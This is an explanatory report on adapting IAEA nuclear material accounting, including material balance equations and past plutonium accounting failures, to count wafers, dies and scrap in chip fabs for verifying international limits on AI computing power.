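# Nuclear-Style Material Accounting for Chip Fabs: Tracking Wafers, Dies and Scrap

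## How nuclear material accounting works and how a fab makes chips

Nuclear material accounting is the bookkeeping a country uses to show where its uranium and plutonium are. Each plant's operator records what arrives, what leaves and what is lost, and periodically counts or measures the stock. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then compare these records with the material itself. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear activities.

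A fab, a plant that makes computer chips, keeps similar records. Its raw material is the wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which many chips are made at once, and its software tracks every wafer through the building. Could inspectors audit a fab the way the IAEA audits a nuclear plant, to establish how many advanced chips it makes? The question matters most in practice for China's 7 nm-class production lines. The label "7 nm" names a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean newer generations.

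Verifying a limit on AI computing power requires knowing how many AI chips exist, because uncounted chips could be used to exceed the limit. For this reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its training limits on finding existing chips, tracking new ones from production onwards and monitoring how all of them are used.

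Inspectors could also look for secret data centres, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable. The chip supply chain is narrow, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could make the first count by visiting data centres or monitoring fabs. Chips are hard to count once they have been distributed. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Monitoring at the fabs would count chips before they are distributed, but it would miss those already in circulation.

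The nuclear precedent covers both safeguards and arms control, and Panda (2026) observes in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post written with James McKeon, that writers on AI often conflate the two. IAEA safeguards apply to a single country's civilian nuclear programme. Their core purpose is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of material that could go into weapons. Diversion means removing declared material for a forbidden or unknown purpose, and a significant quantity is the IAEA's planning figure for one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. In arms control, rival states check each other against agreed limits, such as the number of weapons they hold. An audit of fabs would take its method from safeguards and much of its purpose from arms control. Safeguards don't limit how much uranium a country may hold for its power stations, so inspectors check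 only whether the declared amount is still there. Inspectors at a fab would need to know the total number of chips it made.

### From declaration to inspection

Safeguards start with a declaration. A state reports the amount and location of all the nuclear material on its territory, and inspectors regularly verify those accounts at the declared plants (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the first report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and it must include material in waste stores. The state also fills in a questionnaire on the design of each plant. It then reports every receipt, shipment and loss within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. All the later steps test this declaration, so they are much less useful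 against a plant that the state never declared. Baker says finding such plants depends on intelligence tips and visits to suspect sites.

The next step is to define material balance areas. Each is a zone, often a whole plant, where the operator can determine the quantity of material in every transfer in or out, and the stock inside when necessary. Most nuclear plants form a single area, but large and complicated ones may have several. The reports to the IAEA cover transfers across an area's boundary but not ordinary movements inside it.

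The boundaries of a material balance area depend partly on accuracy and partly on secrecy. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) ties the size of an area to how accurately the operator can close its balance, and recommends using seals and cameras to reduce the amount of measuring. At a state's request, the agency may also set up a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then balance what enters the step against what leaves it, presumably without studying what happens in between. Chip makers guard their recipes closely, so this may be the most useful safeguards provision for anyone designing a fab inspection.

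The IAEA and the state agree on key measurement points in each area, which are places where material appears in a measurable form. Typical ones are the entrance, the exit and the storerooms. A fuel store with numbered racks makes a better measurement point than a pipe full of moving solution.

Between physical counts, the operator keeps a ledger, starting with the result of the last count, adding everything that has come in and subtracting everything that has gone out. The running total is the book inventory, the quantity that should be present. Each entry must have a reference number linking it to an original document, such as a weighing record or a shipping paper, so that an inspector can trace any figure back to when it was first recorded.

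The operator takes a physical inventory at set intervals, commonly once a year. The IAEA's handbook describes the routine. Staff move the material to where every item is accessible, group similar items and put a coloured label on each one they have counted, so that nobody counts it twice. Different people should write and check the lists. Some plants empty their process equipment completely and others only partly. A plant may also keep running, but then the operator needs rules for measuring the material inside the machines.

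The inspectors can begin the following day. They receive the itemised list and the ledger, examine the supporting records and calculate the book inventory themselves. They then count items and check their identities, weigh containers, take samples for the laboratory and use instruments that measure an item's contents without opening it. They also verify the recorded receipts and shipments, and test the operator's measuring system, for example by having the staff measure a standard that the IAEA has supplied.

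### The balance equation

All of this work feeds one subtraction. Its result has the name material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE**

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period. X is the sum of all increases since then, such as deliveries, and Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments and recorded losses. The bracket therefore gives the book inventory. PE is the physical inventory that the operator finds at the end of the period.

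Take an imaginary power station that stores and burns fuel assemblies, which are long bundles of metal tubes packed with uranium pellets. Its account for one year might read:

- PB, assemblies counted at the start: 200
- X, fresh assemblies received: 60
- Y, spent assemblies shipped away: 40
- PE, assemblies counted at the end: 219
- MUF = (200 + 60 − 40) − 219 = 1

The records list 220 fuel assemblies, but the team counted 219. A clerk may have entered one delivery twice, the team may have missed an assembly in the storage pool, or one may have left the site. The equation gives only the size of the discrepancy, so people have to investigate the cause. Material unaccounted for (MUF) can also be negative, if the team counts more assemblies than the records list.

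Each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory, so next year's account will start with 219 assemblies. If nobody explains the missing assembly now, next year's account may balance perfectly without it. The IAEA also adds up MUF over several periods so that an old discrepancy still shows in the total.

A MUF of zero shows only that the stock matches the records, so the records must be checked too. Suppose the station receives 61 fresh assemblies, records 60 and sends the extra one away before the count. The records then show 220, the team counts 220, and MUF is zero. The IAEA therefore regards verifying increases and decreases as essential to the whole balance. It can also check the supplier's records. A receiving plant must first report a delivery at the shipper's figure, then separately report any difference from its own measurement. A dishonest entry at one plant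 will conflict with an honest entry at the other. This check works only when both plants are under accounting, so it would not cover blank wafers that a fab buys from uninspected suppliers.

A power station's real ledger is more complicated than the example. It records uranium and plutonium by weight, including the uranium the reactor consumes and the plutonium it produces. But the physical work at the station is mostly counting fuel assemblies, identifying them and checking that they are intact.

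### Items and bulk material

Fuel assemblies are easy to account for because they are discrete objects. The IAEA's glossary defines an item facility as one that keeps all its nuclear material in items that stay intact while they are there. Most reactors and stores for reactor fuel are item facilities. A bulk handling facility holds or processes loose material, such as powder, liquid or gas. Examples include enrichment plants, fuel fabrication plants and the reprocessing plants that recover plutonium from spent fuel.

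Item accounting and bulk accounting use the same equation to calculate material unaccounted for (MUF). In item accounting, MUF should be zero because items are counted whole, so any other result points to a problem that somebody must investigate. In bulk accounting, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF because every weighing and laboratory analysis carries some error and material sticks to the equipment.

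A plant that presses uranium powder into pellets might have 10,000 kg on its books but find only 9,985 kg by weighing and laboratory analysis. The missing 15 kg may be residue in the pipes, the sum of many tiny weighing errors, or theft. To judge whether the gap is significant, the operator combines the uncertainties of all four terms in the equation into one figure, σMUF, the standard uncertainty of the balance. If σMUF is 20 kg, measurement error alone could easily produce a 15 kg gap. If it is 3 kg, the gap needs an explanation. The IAEA expects errors of 0.2 to 1 per cent of the material at the main types of processing plant, which can still be a lot of plutonium at a large site.

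The IAEA's handbook treats material unaccounted for (MUF) as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, not as a sign in itself that anyone diverted it. A large uncertainty in MUF (σMUF) is a problem whether or not anything was diverted, because a thief who takes less than the normal error leaves a balance that looks normal.

A plant can contain both regimes. Where it suits the site, the IAEA puts the storage and assembly of finished fuel items in one balance area and the processing of loose powder in another, so that errors in measuring the powder don't affect the exact count of items. In a fab, which regime applies at each point depends on what happens to a wafer on its way through.

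### A wafer's months in the fab

A wafer begins as a blank disc, 300 mm across in advanced plants. Its surface is polished extremely smooth because, as the University of Vermont's *Chip fabrication* notes, there is no room for imperfections at the nanometre scale. Releasing one blank into the production line is called a wafer start, and the industry usually measures capacity in wafer starts per month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, Intel's Fab 52 should manage around 40,000 a month when fully equipped, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was heading for around 90,000 a month on its 2 nm process by the end of 2026.

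Wafers travel in groups called lots. *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), a fab engineer's account on the forum LessWrong, says the plant gives each new lot a number and the name of the device it will become. It also says that a lot normally holds 25 wafers, which all follow exactly the same steps unless engineers are experimenting on some of them. A fab also runs test wafers, only to check that its machines are working properly, so not every wafer in the building will become a product.

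The lot travels in a closed plastic carrier called a front-opening unified pod, or FOUP. Small vehicles on overhead rails carry the pods from machine to machine. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reports that the rails in a large fab can extend to 10 km and carry several hundred vehicles. The pod keeps dust away from the wafers, but it is not a seal in the IAEA's sense, which is a device that reveals whether anyone has opened a container.

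At each stop, a machine performs one step on the wafer. One deposits a thin film, usually from vapour. Another adds a light-sensitive coating. A lithography scanner projects light through a photomask, the master template for one layer of the circuit, and etching machines remove the material that the pattern leaves exposed. After cleaning and inspection, the cycle repeats for the next layer. The fab builds the transistors first and then, on top of them, the copper wiring that connects them.

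An advanced logic process takes 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* puts TSMC's 3 nm process at well over 1,000, and Tom's Hardware gives about 5,000 for a modern fab. These figures cover different generations of technology and probably rest on different definitions of a step. Production time is a more reliable measure. Fabs take about 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average, and the best take 0.8. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 mask layers, and a 7 nm chip has 80 to 85 if made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a newer technique that prints fine patterns in fewer passes. Semiconductor Engineering therefore estimates that wafers spend roughly 40 days in the fab for 28 nm chips and 80 to 85 days for 7 nm chips.

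Those estimates date from when 7 nm was new, and factories have since become slower. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), an analysis by the industry's trade association, finds that the average time wafers take to pass through a factory has grown by 14.8 per cent a year since 2020, which is fast enough to double in five years. ECIA, an association of electronics suppliers, gives an average of 12 weeks for manufacturing and more than six months for the most complex products. Three months is a fair working figure for a 7 nm-class wafer, though the actual time could be much longer.

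Wafers spend most of that time waiting. One wafer may need only a minute under the scanner, but its lot cannot move on until every wafer in it has been scanned, and the lot then queues for the next machine. On a typical day, an inspector would therefore find a large share of the plant's wafers sitting in their pods. Wafers that the plant has started but not yet finished, scrapped or shipped are its work in progress. Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, gives their number as the start rate multiplied by the time each wafer takes. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 120,000 in progress.

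The plant's staff track lots with a manufacturing execution system, the fab's central software. It records every active lot's past and future steps and identifies individual wafers. An IAEA inspector would recognise the combination of a ledger and numbered items, but the fab built its ledger to run a business, and the operator controls it.

The line yield is the share of started wafers that make it through the whole process. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the losses to people or robots damaging wafers and to machines processing them wrongly, for instance by skipping a step, doing it twice or using the wrong recipe. Inspections during production catch some of these errors. The parametric test, an electrical test of a special pattern on each wafer just before it leaves the fab, catches more. In the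 balance equation, every wafer that fails belongs under Y, the decreases, and an inspector will want evidence that it failed.

### From wafer to packaged chip

The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies, each with the silicon for one chip. A die keeps that name after it is cut from the wafer, until it is packaged. The number of dies per wafer depends on their size. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes hundreds of chips per wafer, but AI processors are unusually large, often above 500 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it holds at most about 140 dies of 500 square millimetres. In practice it holds fewer, because whole rectangles do not fit along the round edge.

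The wafers go from the fab to wafer probe, where test equipment touches the contacts of each die and checks whether the circuit works. The share of dies that pass is the die yield. Most failures come from tiny defects, such as a stray particle that joins two wires or a pinhole in an insulating layer. Large dies fail more often than small ones at the same defect density, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. Dies near the wafer's edge also fail more often, because film thickness is harder to control there. A formula can estimate the expected yield from defect density and die area, with some error.

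Line yield and die yield affect an account differently. When a wafer breaks, the wafer count falls by one, and an inspector can ask to see the pieces. When half the dies on a wafer fail, the wafer and die counts stay the same. Only the number of working chips changes, and the inspector needs the operator's test results to know that number.

After the probe test, a saw cuts the wafer into dozens or hundreds of dies. Until then, the wafer is much like a fuel assembly for accounting purposes. The fab has altered it hundreds of times, so it does not meet the IAEA's condition that an item's integrity remain unaltered, but it has stayed one object with one identity, and inspectors could count it with an expected MUF of zero. The design fixes how many dies each wafer carries, so the count is still exact after sawing, but only testing shows how many dies work. A fab can therefore use item accounting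 for both wafers and dies, but the number of working chips per wafer depends on yield, which brings back some of the uncertainty of accounting for bulk materials such as powders and liquids.

The good dies go on to packaging, usually at a separate site, where they get electrical connections and a protective housing. TechTarget's *Semiconductor fab* describes a back-end facility that assembles and tests the chips before they are sold, and ECIA allows another four to eight weeks for this work. To become a usable AI chip, a die needs an advanced form of packaging that places it close to stacks of a fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, which calls its version CoWoS, runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware.

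SEMI found that semi-finished wafers have been piling up ahead of CoWoS packaging because packaging capacity is so short. An inspector who counted only packaged chips would miss this stock, which its owner could turn into AI chips within weeks of getting the packaging capacity and memory.

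## How well accounting has worked at nuclear plants

Nuclear accounting has a stated target, so outsiders can judge its record. For plutonium that could go straight into a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, within a month if somebody takes it all at once and within a year if they take it gradually. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that the agency's advisory group recommended at least a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. They conclude that plants handling plutonium in bulk, as liquid or powder, cannot come close to meeting this standard. Reactors and fuel stores have an easier task because they handle whole items, but they have lost track of some too.

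### How uncertain a balance is

If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, their squares add up to the square of σMUF, the balance's standard uncertainty:

**σMUF² = σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²**

If nothing were missing and the operator could repeat a whole year's measurements many times, about two thirds of the results for material unaccounted for (MUF) would fall within one σMUF of zero, and about 95 per cent within two.

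The size of σMUF depends heavily on whether measurement errors cancel out. A plant that measures 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 80 kg might have an error of 1 per cent, or 0.8 kg, on each batch. If the errors are random, high readings largely offset low ones, and the total is uncertain by 8 kg. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated tank, every reading is wrong in the same direction, and the total is wrong by 80 kg. Taking more measurements reduces random error but not the error from a faulty calibration.

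The IAEA's glossary lists the relative uncertainty the agency expects when different types of plant close their material balances. The agency set these values in the 1970s based on operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. The last column converts each percentage into kilograms for a plant that handles one tonne.

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | On 1,000 kg of material |
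|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 2 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 3 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 5 kg |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% | 8 kg |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% | 10 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 40 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 250 kg |

Enrichment plants measure a pure uranium compound in standard cylinders, which is about the easiest kind of bulk measurement. Scrap and waste are harder to measure because they are mixtures with the nuclear material spread unevenly through them.

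Measurements of real scrap can be less accurate than the table suggests. Kuperman and colleagues cite press reports from the mid-1990s that scrap at Tokai, a Japanese nuclear site, contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Moisture and other impurities interfered with the instruments, and measurements of heavily contaminated scrap were uncertain by 10 to 50 per cent. Even a 10 per cent uncertainty on 150 kg is 15 kg, nearly two significant quantities. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that a laboratory could measure it properly. In 1998, the IAEA and the operator announced a five-year programme to do so.

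### One per cent of eight tonnes

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to recover about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel, according to *Ending reprocessing in Japan* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2013). At the expected uncertainty of 1 per cent, σMUF for a year's balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, gives the same figure in a passage that Kuperman and colleagues quote from *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson, 2009).

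The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. They first have to choose how big a MUF should trigger an alarm. If nothing is missing, the result will exceed 1.65 times σMUF about 5 per cent of the time, so that multiple gives the permitted rate of false alarms:

**Alarm threshold = 1.65 × 80 kg = 132 kg**

Now suppose that somebody removes exactly 132 kg. Measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it, so the alarm sounds only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.65 times σMUF:

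**Smallest reliably detectable loss = 132 kg + (1.65 × 80 kg) = 264 kg**

That is 3.3 times σMUF, or 33 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, the theft of one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if nothing had been stolen.

Inspectors could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face frequent false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that the public has come to tolerate oversensitive screening at airports and should do the same for plutonium. Lowering the threshold would have limited benefit at Rokkasho. Even if inspectors raised an alarm at every positive MUF, and were therefore wrong half the time at an honest plant, they would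 have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it was 132 kg or more.

Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the argument about Rokkasho in 1990, before the plant existed. As Lyman recounts, Miller multiplied the annual throughput by the relative uncertainty and by 3.29 (a more exact version of the 3.3 above) and got 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Miller held that the IAEA's detection goals were a fair test of whether safeguards worked, and that large plants handling plutonium in bulk failed it.

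The IAEA had already acknowledged that accounting could not meet the 8 kg goal at such plants. It worked instead to an "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements could detect. James Lovett, a former IAEA official writing in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), put that goal at 250 kg for a plant of Rokkasho's size. The agency dropped the term from its revised criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as a move towards stricter standards, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

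Lovett disputed the figure of 1 per cent. The 250 kg goal rested on estimates of measurement quality from the late 1960s, and Lovett thought 0.3 per cent was a reasonable guess for newer methods. That would lower the detectable loss to 75 kg, which is still more than nine significant quantities. Rokkasho would need an uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent to detect a loss of 8 kg from a single yearly balance. According to Kuperman and colleagues, Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that the plant would fall far short of that goal even at 0.7 or 0.8 per cent.

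### Shorter periods and other evidence

Part of the problem is that a yearly balance contains a year's worth of measurement error. Near-real-time accounting divides the year into much shorter periods. With 8,000 kg spread over 50 weeks, each weekly balance covers 160 kg, and a 1 per cent measurement error is 1.6 kg. Multiplying that by 3.3 gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg, which meets the IAEA's goal.

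That calculation leaves out the difficulty of measuring the material inside the plant each week. Miller recognised that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity, but cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accounting therefore has to work while the plant is running. Lovett explains that at any moment most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in storage tanks between process stages. The operator can measure the volume and concentration in those tanks and estimate the rest.

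Lovett cites estimates that put the gain lower. Two researchers, Gupta and Bicking, kept the uncertainty at 1 per cent and calculated that the method could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg over a year. The yearly figure is low because the method produces 40 to 50 balances in sequence, so statisticians can test whether the running total of MUF has started to climb, as it would if somebody took a little every week. Lovett believed that better measurements could lower the detectable loss to 8 kg, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political.

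Accounting has been harder in practice. The reprocessing plant at Tokai, much smaller than Rokkasho, adopted near-real-time accounting in 1991. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that a major problem there was a lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors. Without them, inspectors cannot calculate σMUF or tell whether a discrepancy is larger than measurement error would explain. The plant also had to estimate the plutonium in pipes, pumps and other equipment that it could not measure directly.

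There seems to have been no formal IAEA answer to Miller, but the system at Rokkasho serves as a practical one. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved always knew the measurements were too weak to detect the loss of one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore added other evidence that the plant was operating as declared:

- They check the stock inside the process about every ten days, when most of it is in tanks they can measure.
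- Instruments track the solutions in the tanks, so inspectors can follow liquid from one vessel to the next.
- About 70 cameras watch the plant, and other sensors record the movement of spent fuel and waste.
- Inspectors can make visits and take samples at short notice.

The system has more than 50 measuring and monitoring installations, and some of its weaknesses concern cost and time. Inspectors spend many hours reviewing the camera footage. The automatic sampling equipment cannot draw from many tanks at once, although all the measurements for a material balance should ideally be taken at the same moment. The operator built scale models of some process equipment to work out how much plutonium the real equipment would contain. Johnson used to run the project, which makes her account of these weaknesses more credible.

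Critics accept that such measures help, but doubt that they can replace accurate accounts. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover every pipe, valve and pump in a reprocessing plant, and that one of Rokkasho's plutonium monitoring systems has an uncertainty of 6 per cent. Combining so many kinds of evidence also makes it hard to estimate the chance of detecting a diversion. Rokkasho's own safeguards team called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in its success, and inspectors at a Chinese fab could not count on that cooperation.

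### Plutonium that was still in the building

In the best-documented accounting failures at bulk plants, no one has shown that any material was stolen. These cases are useful because inspectors at a fab would also have to explain discrepancies that theft didn't cause.

Tokai's plutonium fuel plant opened in 1988, and plutonium powder soon began sticking to the inside of its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material. The operator worked with scientists from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on an instrument that could measure this residue without dismantling the cabinets. Its readings had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg, and 15 per cent of that is more than 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the IAEA could not use these readings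 to rule out the possibility that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

The agency wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. According to the campaign group WISE International, Japanese officials then admitted they had known of the problem since 1988. The clean-out and new equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The IAEA's goal is to detect any diversion of this kind of material within one month.

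Some of the residue was added to the accounts much later. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, describes one such correction. New instruments could measure plutonium stuck to equipment in the glove boxes, and adding it to the account produced most of that year's 11.8 kg gain at Japan's fuel fabrication facility. An unexplained gain can therefore be material that was earlier recorded as lost, so inspectors should investigate surpluses as well as shortages.

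A French plant at Cadarache had similar trouble. When it closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that workers dismantling it in 2009 had already collected 22 kg and expected the total to reach 39 kg. Inspectors counting wafers would not face this error, because a machine cannot slowly accumulate fractions of thousands of wafers, though it may hold a whole wafer that the inventory team overlooks.

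The shortfall at Tokai's reprocessing plant had a different cause. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, which was nearly 3 per cent of everything it had processed. Three months later the government cut the figure to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the ministry's account of the difference:

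- 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste.
- 29 kg had decayed during storage.
- 12 kg had probably stayed in the metal tubes that held the fuel.

Reactor operators calculated the expected amount of plutonium from how long the fuel had been in use, because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's past shipments found biases specific to each type of reactor. Such a bias has the same sign every time, so over 25 years of shipments a small percentage error added up to an amount large enough for 25 bombs.

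The IAEA accepted the explanation. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* quotes its director general as remaining confident that nobody had diverted any material. Lyman is less satisfied, because the waste and the fuel tubes are among the hardest things in the plant to measure, yet the ministry gave figures for them to the kilogram. The doubt is reasonable, since an operator under pressure to explain a gap has an incentive to assign it to streams that nobody can check closely. A fab operator knows exactly how many wafers the fab starts, but if inspectors calculate the expected output of good chips from an assumed yield, a small bias in that assumption will accumulate in the same way.

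### The leak at THORP

The accounts at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at the Sellafield site, detected a real loss, but only after several months. A pipe broke where it fed one of the plant's two tanks for measuring incoming material, and 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked out and collected inside the plant. The fuel contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities).

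Several of the safety detectors that should have caught the leak at THORP were not working. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, the plant's safeguards department noticed that the amount of material measured there did not match the amount the shippers had declared. Staff confirmed the leak a month later. Inspectors from Euratom, the European body responsible for safeguards at the plant, had access to the accounts but apparently did not notice the problem any sooner, according to Lyman.

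The company had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational at THORP. After the leak, it said the system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material from day to day. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. Even if it wasn't one, the episode is a reason not to judge a monitoring system by its operator's description. A test in which inspectors secretly set aside some material and see whether anyone notices would be more convincing.

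The case also shows a benefit of accounting. Comparing the shippers' declarations with THORP's separate measurements of the same material exposed a fault that the safety instruments had missed. The comparison could not show where the plutonium was or whether somebody had taken it, so staff had to go and look.

### Missing fuel rods

Item accounting avoids most of these measurement problems, but people can still lose track of an item. Wafers are items too, so past mistakes with reactor fuel are the closest nuclear parallel to what might go wrong in a fab. Two American power stations, both under domestic regulation rather than routine IAEA inspection, provide examples.

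In 2000, staff checking old records at the Millstone plant in Connecticut realised they could not account for two spent fuel rods, the metal tubes that make up a fuel assembly. Workers had taken them out of their assembly in the 1970s, and the last record of them in the storage pool dated from 1980. The rods were never found. After searching the pool and the paperwork, the owner concluded that they had most likely gone by mistake to a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste.

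In 2004, staff at Vermont Yankee could not find two pieces of a broken fuel rod that their records listed as being in the storage pool. About three months later they found both pieces in the same pool, in a different container than they had expected.

The plants lost track of the rods because their ledgers tracked whole assemblies, and these rods had been removed from theirs. This happened even though the rods were radioactive, dangerous to handle and easy to detect, and few people would have wanted to steal them. A yearly count of complete assemblies won't reveal that a loose rod is missing unless someone gave the rod its own entry when it left the assembly. At Millstone the error went unnoticed for about 20 years, and by then most of the people who might have remembered what happened to the rods had left.

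Vermont Yankee's mistake was less serious, since the pieces were on site all along and only their recorded location was wrong. But until staff found them, the account looked the same as it would have after a theft. How long such a case takes to settle depends on how well people recorded each move.

Fabs also have items that an inspector could miss, like the loose rod. Engineers pull single wafers out of a lot for analysis, wafers break, and a saw eventually cuts each wafer into many dies. An inspector could count every full pod correctly and still miss a wafer that left its lot months earlier. The ledger would need a new entry each time a wafer left its lot or was broken or cut into pieces, and inspectors would need to count loose wafers and fragments as well as full pods.

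## Balancing wafer starts against finished wafers

An inspector could divide a fab into three material balance areas, the zones for which the IAEA keeps separate accounts. These would be a store for blank wafers, the production line, and an area where staff test and ship finished wafers.

| Balance area | What comes in | What goes out | Where to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-wafer store | New wafers from suppliers, used wafers returning after cleaning | Wafer starts, test wafers for the machines | Receiving dock, shelves, release station |
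| Production line | Wafer starts | Finished wafers, scrap, laboratory samples | Release station, pod storage, machines, scrap bench, exit |
| Test and shipping | Finished wafers | Shipments to packaging, wafers rejected at probe | Entrance, finished-wafer store, shipping dock |

The IAEA's key measurement points include the places where a plant measures what it discards, so scrap needs its own counting point.

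Neighbouring areas share a boundary, so each transfer appears in two accounts. If the blank store issues 20,000 wafers for production and the line records 19,900 starts, somebody has to explain the other 100. This check is weaker than the nuclear comparison of shipper and receiver records, because one company keeps both sets of records. It would be stronger if inspectors had their own wafer counter at the release station.

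Wafers can also be lost after they leave the line. In a survey of chip makers, Leachman counted wafers lost at the probe test separately from failed dies on the wafers that survived it. Die yield covers only the surviving wafers, so an inspector who used it to estimate wafer numbers from chip numbers would miss those lost at the test. A separate balance for the test area would include them.

### One month's wafer account

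For the production line, the balance equation becomes:

**MUF = (wafers in progress at the start + wafers started − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped) − wafers in progress at the end**

"Shipped" here means sent from the line to the test area. The numbers of starts, shipments and scrapped wafers come from the operator's records, but the number of wafers still in progress at the end must come from a count on the factory floor.

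Inspectors need the actual number of starts, which published figures don't give. The OECD defines wafer starts per month as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, and usually converts the figure into 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so a fab that can start 20,000 300 mm wafers a month is listed as starting 45,000.

The account for an invented fab might read:

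- Wafers in progress, counted on the first day of the month: 60,000
- Wafers started: 20,000
- Wafers shipped: 18,600
- Wafers scrapped: 900
- Book inventory: 60,000 + 20,000 − 18,600 − 900 = 60,500
- Wafers in progress, counted at the end of the month: 60,300
- MUF = 60,500 − 60,300 = 200

A MUF of 200 wafers should set off an investigation, even though it is only 0.33 per cent of the book inventory. A gap of that proportion would hardly attract attention at a plant that makes uranium fuel, where the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent. Wafers are counted individually rather than weighed or sampled, so there is no comparable measurement error. A wafer has room for roughly 110 whole AI processors of 500 square millimetres, so the missing wafers could hold about 22,000 dies, though many of those would fail.

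People still make mistakes in a wafer count, such as overlooking pods or forgetting to record a broken wafer. But each mistake concerns particular wafers, so the fab's software can list the 200 missing ones by number, whereas a nuclear operator who is short of 15 kg of powder has no such list. The list may suggest a cause. Eight complete lots of 25 would point to a few pods that the team overlooked or somebody removed, while single wafers from 200 different lots would look more like careless recording of breakages.

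The total can also hide larger differences. If 260 listed wafers are missing and the team finds 60 that aren't on the list, MUF is still 200. Inspectors should check the records against the floor wafer by wafer and ask where the 60 extra wafers came from.

The figure of 900 scrapped wafers is a guess, since chip makers rarely publish their scrap rates. It amounts to about 5 per cent of the fab's wafers. Fabs often track scrap per 1,000 moves, according to the *FabTime Newsletter* (2026) from INFICON, which sells factory software. If a move is one wafer completing one step, and each wafer needs 1,000 steps, the example fab makes about 20 million moves a month. Scrapping just one wafer in roughly 22,000 moves, or 0.045 per 1,000, is then enough to lose 900 wafers a month.

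Scrapped wafers may still be useful. TSMC turns some of its scrap wafers into dummy dies, pieces of silicon that strengthen advanced packages. A scrap entry therefore needs evidence of what happened to the wafer afterwards.

### The records a fab already keeps

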